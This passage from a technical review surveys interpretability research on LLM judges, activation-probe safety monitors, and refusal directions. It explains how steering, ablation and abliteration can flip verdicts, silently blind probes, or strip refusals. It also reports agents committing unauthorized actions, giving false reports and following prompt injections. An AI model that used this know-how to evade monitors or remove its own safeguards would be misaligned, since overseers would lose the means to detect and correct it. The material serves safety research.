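A judge's verdict can also depend on the required answer format. Gemma 3 12B rated two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) investigates the source of such contradictions in five open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using tasks that cover grammar, logical consistency, similarity, helpfulness and review sentiment.

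Feldhus and colleagues traced which attention heads and feed-forward layers accounted for the difference in rating between a good example and a bad one. Some of these components, which they call the Latent Evaluator, mattered both for ratings from 1 to 5 and for answers in words. Others, mostly in later layers, mattered for only one format and seemed to turn the shared judgment into an answer in that format.

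To test this, the researchers computed the average difference between activations for good and bad examples at each component of the Latent Evaluator. They then added twice that difference to the activations while the model worked on another task. The table shows average ratings before and after this steering. In the middle column, the differences came from grammar ratings and the model rated logical consistency. In the last column, they came from yes-or-no answers about similarity and the model rated similarity from 1 to 5.

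| Model | Different task, same format | Same task, different format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.75 → 4.94 | 2.86 → 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.32 → 4.98 | 3.04 → 3.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.27 → 4.21 | 3.40 → 2.74 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.87 → 4.96 | 2.94 → 3.01 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.36 → 4.94 | 3.71 → 3.70 |

Vectors learned from grammar raised ratings of logical consistency in all five models, while vectors learned in another format had little or inconsistent effect. Vectors could also lower ratings. In Gemma 3 12B, vectors learned from the logic task could move the average helpfulness rating from 2.32 up to 5.00 or down to 1.02.

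Pushes this strong can make a judge useless. Qwen2.5 7B gave almost every example a 5 for logic, and the standard deviation of those ratings fell from 1.53 to 0.05. A uniform shift preserves the gap between good and bad answers only until the scores reach the end of the scale.

In Gemma 3 12B, vectors learned from the logic task raised the average similarity rating from 3.44 to 4.61, while ten control sets of random vectors of the same length lowered it to between 1.80 and 2.21. The increase was therefore specific to the learned vectors, but the random vectors changed the rating by at least as much. At this strength, someone who only wanted to lower ratings wouldn't need to know a particular direction.

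This experiment also changed several components at once, each along its own vector. A stricter test changed one learned dimension in a single attention head of Gemma 3 12B. This lowered average ratings by only 0.42 and 0.49 points, but ten random alternatives moved them by less than 0.01. The smaller intervention gives cleaner evidence that a specific direction matters, though alone it would change few verdicts by much.

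Feldhus and colleagues also tried patching, which replaces activations with those from another run. They saved the Latent Evaluator's activations while the model rated a good example, then inserted them while the model answered a categorical question about a bad one. In Qwen2.5 7B, this flipped at least 99% of answers on logic, similarity and helpfulness. In Gemma 3 27B, it flipped 97% of answers on similarity but no more than about 5% on any other task. In Llama 3.1 8B, it flipped no more than 25% on any task.

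The researchers attribute the failures to the components that produce the answer, which don't always work with activations from another format. They acknowledge that the judgment itself might instead take a different form in each format. Either way, a direction that controls a judge's ratings may not control its yes-or-no verdicts, so a test of one output format is weak evidence about another.

### What a probe can read and what a judge uses

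These interventions show what can change a verdict, but not necessarily what normally produces it. Suppose a judge prefers answer A whenever x₁ + x₂ > 0. In ordinary comparisons, x₂ is always 0, so the verdict depends only on x₁, which depends on the lengths of the answers. Steering along x₂ can still flip the verdict. A third variable, x₃, tracks which answer is better, so a probe can read quality from it, but changing x₃ never affects the verdict.

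*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) treats these claims separately in a study of 64 open-weight evaluators. The study first tested what probes could read from the judges' activations. On a benchmark where the answer that looks better is actually worse, the verdicts of 50 judges matched human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders of the answers. Probes trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%.

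Much of that difference comes from length, since always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9% on this benchmark. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels. So the activations contain information about quality that the verdicts don't reflect. But on two tasks where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, probes agreed with human scores no better than the judges' own scores did.

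A probe can also predict when a judge's verdict will depend on the order of the answers. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) compared the verdicts of four small judges on 534 pairs of answers, each presented in both orders. Swapping the answers changed which one the judge preferred in 32–50% of pairs. A linear probe on the activation just before the first verdict predicted these flips with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.85. This was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than a baseline that included the judge's stated confidence, the answers' lengths and the judge's first choice. Shaik and colleagues note that this doesn't show that the judges use the signal.

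Mukherjee and Sitaram then intervened on 41 judges to find out what could change a verdict. The earliest layer where patching flipped the verdict was, at the median, 58% of the way through the model. Applying the model's final readout to intermediate activations didn't reveal the verdict until 91% of the way through, so an edit can determine the outcome well before a simple readout shows it.

Steering along bias directions flipped about 67% of verdicts, but a judge reduced to guessing between two answers would flip about half. The removal experiments are more informative. Disabling the attention heads most responsible for position bias reduced that bias by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Ablating the length direction changed the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight overcorrection. Agreement with human labels stayed the same.

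Ablation gives better evidence than steering of what a judge uses. In the example above, setting x₂ to zero would change nothing, because x₂ is already zero in every ordinary comparison. But ablation can disrupt later computation. Mukherjee and Sitaram do not settle whether the judges use the preference information that probes recover.

It is also unclear how much of the ordinary variation in Qwen3Guard's verdicts depends on the explicitness direction. The verdicts vary with how explicit a request is, and steering along the direction changes them, but neither result measures that dependence. A more direct test would be to ablate the direction and check whether indirect and blunt versions of a request then get the same verdict.

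## Are monitors that read activations less exposed?

Activation probes are no less exposed to changes along one direction than monitors that read text, though they take almost no compute to run and can use information that never appears in the text. A linear probe's output depends on a single projection, and the probes Karne tested missed more reworded requests than three of the four guard models did. Probes also have weaknesses of their own, because typos or an update to the model can shift the activations they read.

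### What a probe costs

A probe uses activations the model has already computed, so it adds little more than a dot product. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) gives the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

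In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured how much this saving reduces accuracy. They trained classifiers to detect prompts seeking information about biological weapons. Their better probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. But a probe that averaged activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which added about 0.6% to the main model's running cost.

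About 2,500 of the 6,500 harmful test prompts came from red-teamers, who try to get past a system's safeguards. But they had attacked other models, without access to the probes or knowledge of them. The researchers warn that probes could do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model the attacker is manipulating.

### A safety classifier built on one direction

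Probes can be this simple because safe and unsafe inputs often separate along one direction. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, built a safety classifier on this fact. For each layer, they computed

w ∝ S⁻¹(μ_unsafe − μ_safe)

where S measures how activations vary within each class. Without S⁻¹, this would be the difference-in-means direction. Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot among safe inputs or among unsafe ones. The researchers chose the layer where projections onto w best separated 100 validation examples, then trained a linear probe there on 500 examples.

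The tests covered eight small models and eight domains, plus separate sets of prompt injections (instructions meant to override the model's original ones) and subtle hate speech. The table shows F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of flagged inputs that are unsafe. The probe uses activations from Llama 3.2 3B, and the last column gives the highest score among the guard models tested on each set.

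| Test set | Probe | Best guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Law | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Regulation (two sets) | 0.93, 0.98 | 0.63, 0.80 |
| Code | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Human resources (two sets) | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.85, 0.82 |
| Education | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Social media (three sets) | 0.79–0.83 | 0.70–0.72 |
| Prompt injections | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Subtle hate speech | 0.74 | 0.67 |

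The hate speech result is weaker than it looks, because a classifier that flags everything would get an F1 of 0.67 if half the texts are unsafe. The researchers also trained separate probes for 16 languages other than English, and F1 with the same model ranged from about 0.75 in Arabic to 0.83 in German. They didn't run the guard models on those languages.

Ermellino and colleagues describe probes as significantly more robust than guard models, but they compared accuracy on fixed, single-turn prompts. Each probe was also trained on 500 examples from the dataset it was tested on, and the guard models had no such training. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from the probes learning each dataset's own definition of "unsafe". They acknowledge that real users may rephrase a request or spread it over several turns.

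Its test of whether the direction has a causal role is also weaker than the paper suggests. The researchers took activations that the probe had correctly flagged, subtracted a multiple of the probe's own direction, and ran the same probe on the result. Nearly all the labels flipped to "safe", while random directions flipped almost none. But subtracting a large enough multiple of a linear probe's own direction always flips its label. The rest of the model never processed the altered activations, so this experiment can't show whether the model uses the direction.

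### Predicting a behavior without causing it

A probe's direction can predict a behavior without influencing it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separates prediction from influence using sparse autoencoder features. In the experiment, a model answered True or False under a deceptive prompt. Some features were aligned only with the probe's direction, while others, the shared features, also had a strong effect on the output. Ablating the probe-only features changed the probe's readout by 0.24 in relative terms, compared with 0.05 for the shared features. But ablating the shared features flipped the model's answer far more often.

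A direction that only predicts a behavior is enough for a monitor as long as inputs resemble the monitor's training data. But the signal can change while the behavior stays the same. If the direction also drives the behavior, the probe is harder to evade. For example, if such a probe detects an agent's intention to delete files, lowering its score would tend to stop the agent from deleting them.

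This protection depends on what the probe detects. Lowering the projection onto a harmfulness direction may make the model itself treat the request as harmless, so that both the monitor and the model fail. It is therefore more reassuring for a probe to read a causal direction when it detects actions than when it detects harmful requests.

### What ablation does to a probe

Suppose a probe reads layer 12 and flags a request when w·x exceeds a positive threshold, where w has length 1. Someone then ablates a direction r. If the edit applies at layer 12 itself, the probe's new score is

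w·x′ = w·x − (w·r)(r·x)

If r is the direction the probe reads, every request scores 0, so the probe flags nothing and its recall and false positive rate are both zero. Its scores change little when the two directions are nearly perpendicular. With a cosine of 0.1, about what Zhao and colleagues found between harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2, a request with w·x = 4 and r·x = 5 still scores 3.5.

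The position of the edit matters as much as the angle. The table assumes that r is the probe's own direction.

| Place of the ablation | Probe's score on the request | Model's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer up to and including layer 12 | Zero for every request | May change |
| Only layers after 12 | Unchanged | May change |
| Nowhere | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Abliteration belongs in the first row because it also changes the layers before the probe. The effect of editing a single earlier layer is less predictable, since the layers between the edit and the probe can write the component back.

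In the second row, the probe can still flag a request that the model no longer refuses. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer, but an edit that started only after layer 12 would leave that layer's activations on the user's request unchanged. But once the model writes a different answer, the new tokens pass through the early layers too, and the probe's score on them can differ.

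The third row doesn't guarantee safety either, because an attacker might ablate a different direction. The work on refusal cones showed that a model can stop refusing while the projection onto the usual refusal direction stays the same.

Information can also remain in the activation when a probe returns zero. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which the activation is two numbers, (y, y), where y is the fact to detect. If a probe reads the first number, ablating its direction leaves (0, y). That probe then returns zero, but a new probe can read y from the second number. Whether the model's behavior changes depends on which of the two numbers the later layers use.

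The same thing happened in small models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. On the bracket task, removing the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, but a refitted probe was as accurate as the original. Jiang concludes that neither a large drop in performance nor a near-zero one shows whether the model needed the information. The argument applies to any linear probe, although these were not safety probes. An operator who knows about the edit may be able to fix the monitor by retraining it, but one who doesn't know will see only that the monitor never raises an alarm.

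### Probes in production

Google and Anthropic have both tested probes for use in products. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Training on long prompts takes a lot of compute, so they trained most of the probes only on short ones. The test set included harmful requests buried in prompts of up to about a million tokens, conversations that turned harmful over several turns, known jailbreaks, and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

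The table shows the percentage of attacks each monitor missed and, in the last column, its false positive rate on long harmless prompts. For comparison, the last row shows Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

| Monitor | Short | Long | Multi-turn | Known jailbreaks | Stories | FPR, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 14 | 99 | 63 | 70 | 48 | 0.5 |
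| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 14 | 13.6 |
| Attention probe | 10 | 88 | 36 | 2 | 43 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, best short window | 9 | 3 | 26 | 2 | 42 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 6 | 14 | 9 | 21 | 0.7 |

The first probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over all tokens. If 100 harmful tokens each score 10 points above the rest in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average rises by only about 0.001. Using the highest moving average instead fixes this, but longer prompts then give the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. The probe that does this flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

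The researchers chose the fourth monitor for further tests. It scores short windows of tokens and keeps the highest score, which largely solved the problem with long prompts even though the monitor wasn't trained on any. It still missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. Kramár and colleagues used their findings to deploy probes in Gemini, but they acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defense.

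Anthropic's results under attack are better. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses activations from all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. That nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Probes that used fewer layers did worse.

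The researchers then had red-teamers attack a full system in which a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of real traffic, to a separate classifier. This test partly addresses the caveat in the 2025 study. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, the red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The full system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic.

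An earlier version without a probe had five such vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find about 1.7, so finding one in the new system isn't clear evidence that the probe made it more robust. The evidence that the new system uses less computation is much stronger, since it needed about an eighth as much. The red-teamers could only send text, so the test didn't measure robustness against someone who can edit activations.

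### Typos and unfamiliar data

Some failures don't require an attacker. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts from Llama 3.1 8B's activation at the end of the user's message. They then added an average of 3.3 ordinary typing errors to each test prompt, such as a neighboring letter or the wrong punctuation mark. At a false positive rate of 1%, recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, although AUROC barely changed, from 0.998 to 0.993.

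A typo rotates the activation at the affected token by 43–56° on average, but less than 15% of that rotation remains about ten tokens later. A probe that reads only the last token is therefore most vulnerable to errors near the end of the message. A more complex classifier reading the same token lost as much recall as the linear probe (12.5 points), so the weakness comes from where the probe reads rather than from its being linear.

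Probes that combined scores across the whole message lost at most 0.5 points. But when every second word had a typo, the ones that focused on the most informative tokens lost about 4 points, and one that averaged over all tokens lost 17.

The effect also suggests a fix that takes little extra compute. The researchers added about 30 fixed tokens after the message, for the probe's use only, and read the activation at the last one. After retraining, the probe lost only 0.6 points of recall to typos. Training the original probe on text with typos still left a loss of 3.7 points.

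Unfamiliar data lowered probe performance far more than typos did. When David and colleagues held out whole datasets from training, AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92 across five types of probe, even without typos. On the seven held-out datasets that contained both harmless and malicious prompts, the original probe's recall at a 1% FPR was only 39%, and the added tokens raised it to 47%. These results are a good reason to be cautious about the near-perfect scores that Ermellino and colleagues obtained by training and testing on the same datasets.

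### Fine-tuning can leave a probe out of date

A probe's direction is fitted to one version of a model. Suppose the difference between harmful and harmless activations keeps its length during fine-tuning but rotates by 60°. The old probe then measures only half of that difference, because cos 60° = 0.5. Its threshold may also be wrong if fine-tuning has shifted the average activation.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested how often probes get worse when the model they read is updated. Duan trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then updated the models and left the probes unchanged. The updates included quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, and LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of additional weights. Across 2,520 combinations of probe and update, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1–3% of cases after quantization and in 43–54%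 after fine-tuning.

Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmfulness. Probes that distinguish unsafe requests from similar safe ones were the most stable, with a large drop in 8% of cases. They held up well even after fine-tuning on safety and refusal, so training that targets a behavior doesn't necessarily break the probe for it.

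AUROC again understated the practical losses. The median harmfulness probe lost 0.024 in AUROC but 10 points of recall at a 1% FPR. Retrained probes recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that the information was still present but no longer lay along the old direction. In a follow-up test, realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired all 111 cases that needed it, without new labels. The practical danger is therefore mostly that nobody checks the probe after an update.

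The problem is harder to notice when developers use a probe's score as a training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score can then fall while the unwanted behavior continues, and tests probes that update along with the model.

### Catching an agent before it acts

The most favorable recent evidence for probes comes from agents, models that carry out tasks by using software tools. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) uses pairs of tasks that differ in one fact, such as a line in a policy, which determines whether the agent may take an action. The researchers trained a linear readout on the agent's activations just before it writes the command. The training data included the same action in both authorized and unauthorized forms, so the readout couldn't succeed just by recognizing risky actions.

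Across four open-weight models, the readout predicted violations with an AUROC of 0.94. When it raised an alarm, the system steered the agent and had it rewrite that step. If the alarm went off again later in the task, the system asked an approver before running the action. In Gemma 4 26B, this cut the share of unauthorized tasks that ended in a violation from 70% to 9%, and the agent still completed all its authorized work. The effect was much smaller in gpt-oss 20B, where the share fell from 78% to 60%.

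Fayyazi and colleagues also tested prompt injections from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides the attacker's instructions in material returned by the agent's tools. At first, the readout didn't respond to injections signed in the user's name. The researchers explain that the readout detects whether the agent believes an action is unauthorized, and a forged instruction changes that belief. The same kind of failure occurs with a harmfulness probe when the input that misleads the model also misleads the monitor.

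After calibration on 29 AgentDojo tasks, the readout could distinguish injections the agent followed from injections it ignored and from harmless tool use, with an AUROC of 0.92–0.98 on held-out examples. On 68 new tasks, the system cut attack success from 11.7% to 5.7% in Gemma 4 and from 28.5% to 17.5% in gpt-oss. Performance on harmless tasks changed by no more than 1.4 points in either model. Despite the high AUROC, about half of the previously successful attacks on Gemma 4 and about 60% of those on gpt-oss still got through.

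The readout wasn't clearly more accurate than a monitor that reads the agent's text. Once the agent had written its plan, a language model reading that plan predicted violations about as well, and a system based on that model prevented about as many. The readout was faster at that point, taking less than a tenth of a second per action instead of 33 seconds.

Activations helped more when the text was less informative. The researchers also tried to predict whether an agent would give a false report after a violation. When they told agents to keep permissions out of their written reasoning, the activation readout had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the language model reading the text. Without that instruction, the readout (0.67) and the language model (0.65) were about equal, and a simple classifier trained on the text did better than both (0.76).

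The injections came from an existing benchmark, and nobody designed them to evade this readout. An attacker can shape activations to mislead a probe, so these results are better evidence about ordinary failures and known attacks than about a determined adversary.

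## Who could move such a direction in a deployed system?

Whether someone can exploit a single-direction vulnerability depends mostly on their access to the model. In the steering and ablation experiments, researchers could change any activation. Few people have that much control over a model that someone else runs, but some have partial control, and an operator can change activations by accident.

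| Who | What they can change | Safeguards at risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who holds the weights | Weights and activations | Refusal, and any monitor they run themselves | Strong for refusal, including in recent models |
| An operator who steers for a harmless purpose | Activations, with a fixed vector | Refusal, and perhaps probes in the same model | Good for refusal, mostly in older models; indirect for probes |
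| A customer of a service that offers steering | Activations, through the service's controls | Refusal | One case study on an 8B model |
| A supplier of steering data or vectors | The vector that an operator later adds | Refusal | Experiments on two small models |
| A supplier of an altered model | A guard's or judge's weights, before the defender installs it | That guard's or judge's verdicts | Indirect, from results on other edits |
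| A user who can only send text | Activations, indirectly | Refusal, guards, probes and judges | Strong that wording changes verdicts, weaker that one direction explains it |

### Holding the weights

Someone with a model's weights can permanently remove the refusal direction and run the edited model in private. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this to an open-weight model, but only the developer's staff or someone who steals the weights could do it to a closed model such as Claude.

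A recent example is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, report that simple techniques, including abliteration, got past the model's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated attempts. Wright (2026), in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*, reports that the original model scored about 90% on three refusal benchmarks. The abliterated version scored 3% on JailbreakBench, 2% on HarmBench and 12% on StrongREJECT, without a significant loss of ability. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which is a reason for some caution, but the numbers are in line with Young's results for altered models that others had published.

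Fasano and colleagues also report that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This is weak evidence about whether Claude's refusals depend on a single direction, because an outsider can't abliterate a model without its weights. Closed weights protect a model from this attack even if its refusals are just as fragile.

The Anthropic report also includes an excerpt from the abliterated model's reasoning about a user's request for help killing people. The reasoning includes ethical objections to helping but ends with a decision to help. This is only one example, but it fits the earlier finding that a model can stop refusing while still representing a request as harmful.

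It hardly matters to people who hold the weights whether one direction can flip a guard model's verdict, because they can choose not to run the guard. But refusal is part of the same weights as the abilities they want, so they can't remove it without editing the model. The single-direction account has therefore had more practical consequences for refusal than for monitors.

### How widely altered models circulate

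Most people who use an altered model don't need to edit it themselves. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open-weight models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" (the name of a tool that removes refusals).

That figure counts tags, not distinct models that lost their refusals through a change along one direction. Some developers make "uncensored" models by fine-tuning, and one altered model can appear several times in different file formats. But the count misses altered models without these tags. It also doesn't measure how many people use altered models or for what.

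Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. But a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for any of these purposes. In early October, the platform removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for offensive cyberattacks. In November, it still hosted another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same creator, who says the model refuses 7.5% of harmful requests.

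People disagree about how much harm this sharing does. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals just turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Surrey, grants that determined criminals could edit a model themselves, but thinks unrestricted, large-scale distribution adds to the risk. Arditi, whose 2024 experiments led to abliteration, said he felt "a bit torn".

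Young's results give Woodward's view some support. Young's direction-based edits left most of Olmo 3.1's refusals in place, whereas a version published by someone else refused almost nothing. Sharing edited models may therefore do more than save people time, because someone who downloads one may get a much more effective edit than they could easily make.

Companies have also started selling access to altered models. In *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026), Wright describes Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup that on August 31, 2026 launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its usual safeguards. The company says it removed the mechanisms behind refusal and changed nothing else. Its customers don't need the skill to edit a model of this size themselves.

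A spokesperson told Wright that the company's models still won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. So a company can remove refusals and still keep some restrictions. If it hosts the altered model itself, it can put a guard in front of it, and its customers have no more control over that guard than any other outsider does. But if it publishes the weights, others can run the model without the guard. At the time, the United States had no federal rule requiring developers to build particular safeguards into their models, and its voluntary checks before release exempted open-source models.

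The main argument for open weights is that more people can examine a model and find its flaws. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, made this case in an open letter in July 2026, before Stokel-Walker reported on Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. Most of what researchers know about the refusal direction does come from open-weight models. Developers can use that knowledge to train better models, but they can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

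### Steering that weakens refusal by accident

An operator who runs a model for others may steer it for harmless reasons, such as making it write in a certain style. The steering vector can still change how the model responds to harmful requests, even though the operator doesn't want to remove any safeguards and the users never see the activations.

To test how much the choice of vector matters, Korznikov and colleagues generated 1,000 random directions and added each one at a single layer, both while the model read a request and while it answered. They used the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Another model, Qwen3 8B, labeled the answers as safe or unsafe. It counted incoherent answers as safe, so a steered model couldn't score as harmful just by producing nonsense.

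The rise in harmful compliance from zero to 1–13% comes from the revised version of the paper. The first version gave a range of 2–27%. In that version, Llama 3 8B complied with 17% of requests overall and 27% of those about malware and hacking.

These steps were large, at 0.75 to 2 times the length of the average activation in the first version. In the earlier example with 4,096 independent entries, a random step twice as long as the activation has a length of 128 and typically moves the projection onto any fixed direction by 2 standard deviations. About half of all random vectors would move it toward less refusal, so it isn't surprising that some of them break refusal. The result doesn't show that smaller steps would do the same.

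Operators have no use for random vectors, so the researchers also steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, which correspond to recognizable concepts. These raised compliance with harmful requests by 1–4 percentage points more than random vectors did. Of 1,000 features, 817 produced some harmful compliance. However, the most effective one worked on only 35 of the 100 requests, and a feature that worked on one request often failed on another. An operator who tested a feature on a handful of harmful requests could easily miss that it makes the model comply with others.

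Vectors for personality traits and behaviors can have larger effects. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues computed such vectors for six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions that paired an answer showing a trait with one showing its opposite, and averaged the difference between the activations at the two answer letters. The traits included self-awareness, openness, sycophancy and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems, and none was explicitly about refusal.

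On plain harmful requests, steering typically changed attack success by less than 15 percentage points. It had much larger effects when the researchers also used simple prompt templates that discourage refusal. Steering then raised attack success by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait and the model. In the paper's leading example, steering Qwen2.5 14B toward self-awareness raised attack success from 4% to 42% without a template, and combining steering with a simple attack raised it to 80%.

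A trait's name doesn't reliably predict the effect. Steering toward sycophancy usually made models comply more, as one might expect, but steering toward coordination with other AI systems made them more resistant. The vector's overlap with the refusal direction was a much better predictor. If v is the steering vector and r the refusal direction, the researchers fitted

change in attack success per unit of steering = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r)

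where γ₀ and γ₁ are constants for each model. In five of the six models, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95, so vectors that pointed away from refusal raised attack success. There was no clear relationship in the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B. In Qwen2.5 32B, γ₁ was −193, which means that lowering the cosine by 0.1 added about 19 percentage points to attack success per unit of steering. In Llama 2 7B, the same difference in cosine added fewer than 4 points.

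Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to this overlap. That may be true, but the cosine ignores the vector's length, and a unit of steering adds the whole vector. If the vectors in larger models are longer relative to the spread of activations along r, the same cosine produces a larger shift along r relative to that spread. The fit also uses few vectors, about nine per model judging by the reported p-values.

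Overlap with the refusal direction can't be the whole explanation, because Korznikov and colleagues broke refusal with vectors that had almost no overlap with it. The length of their steps may be part of the explanation. A step changes the projection onto the refusal direction by its length times its cosine with that direction, so in the 4,096-dimensional example, a step of 128 with a cosine of only −0.02 lowers the projection by about 2.6 standard deviations. The vectors might also suppress refusal through other directions, such as the representationally independent ones that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

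### Helpfulness and formatting as hidden costs

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) separated the operator from the attacker most clearly. In their setup, the operator chooses a steering vector and applies it to every conversation. The attacker can't see or change the vector and can only send text and read the replies. They tested steering for two common purposes on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B.

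The first was to reduce refusals of harmless requests. The researchers paired 100 ordinary instructions with the opening of a refusal and with the opening of a helpful answer, found the direction that separated the two, and steered toward helpfulness. The second was to make the model return its answer in JSON, a structured text format that other programs can read. They computed the direction for this from requests with and without an instruction to use JSON.

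The JSON vector doesn't add the same amount to every activation. Let u be its direction and m the average projection of the JSON requests onto u. The activation then becomes

x′ = x + (m − u·x)u

so every activation ends up with the projection m. Ablation is the special case where m = 0. This makes the edit gentler for activations that are already close to the JSON average.

Both kinds of steering did what the operator wanted, at least on average:

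| Model | Harmless requests refused | Valid JSON answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9% → 6% | 61% → 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% → 0% | 63% → 69% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% → 1% | 69% → 81% |

Both also raised attack success on the 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. Success rose further, to more than 80% and in some cases nearly 99%, when the attacker used automated methods that repeatedly rewrite a request in response to the model's replies. These methods can also succeed against unsteered models, so steering isn't responsible for all of that success.

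The result for the helpfulness vector is less surprising given how the researchers computed it. They reversed a refusal direction, and although all the training requests were harmless, the refusals were worded similarly to what the model would say to a harmful request. The operator would also have gained very little in Llama 3 8B, since the model already refused only 2% of harmless requests.

The JSON result is more worrying because the vector has no obvious connection to safety. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the probabilities of the first few tokens most and made refusal openings less likely. If an answer starts another way, the model tends to continue it, and an answer in JSON usually starts with a bracket rather than "I cannot". Epifantsev and colleagues found something similar when they asked for a single-letter answer, but here the user didn't have to ask for any format.

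Steering and text attacks can be much more harmful together than separately. Suppose a model refuses when the projection onto its refusal direction is above 1, and a harmful request has a projection of 4. If an operator adds a steering vector that lowers the projection to 2, the model still refuses and passes a test on plain harmful requests. But an attacker now needs wording that lowers the projection by only 1 instead of 3. Operators who steer a model therefore learn more from testing it under attack than from checking whether it still refuses plain requests.

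### Removing the harmful part of a steering vector

If a vector weakens refusal because it overlaps with the refusal direction, one fix is to remove the overlap before using the vector. Li and colleagues did this and found that it consistently reduced the vectors' effect on attack success. But in a later paper, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) report that this fix doesn't reliably restore refusal, and they propose learning which direction to remove.

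Let q be a direction of length 1. The corrected vector is

v* = v − q(q·v)

The method chooses q to make the model as likely as possible to refuse harmful requests, subject to two limits. The corrected vector must have nearly the same effect on the target trait as the original, and it must not make the model refuse more harmless requests than it did without steering. The method does not change the model's weights.

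The researchers tested vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. They used plain harmful requests, three prompt templates and three automated attacks. The learning process had not included the automated attacks. The table gives average attack success in percent, with the worst case in parentheses.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
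|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 (43.5) | 35.0 (63.5) | 33.6 (61.4) | 15.7 (29.5) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 (20.6) | 26.8 (59.5) | 18.8 (35.9) | 7.5 (20.3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 (4.7) | 12.5 (51.2) | 10.8 (51.4) | 2.3 (8.3) |

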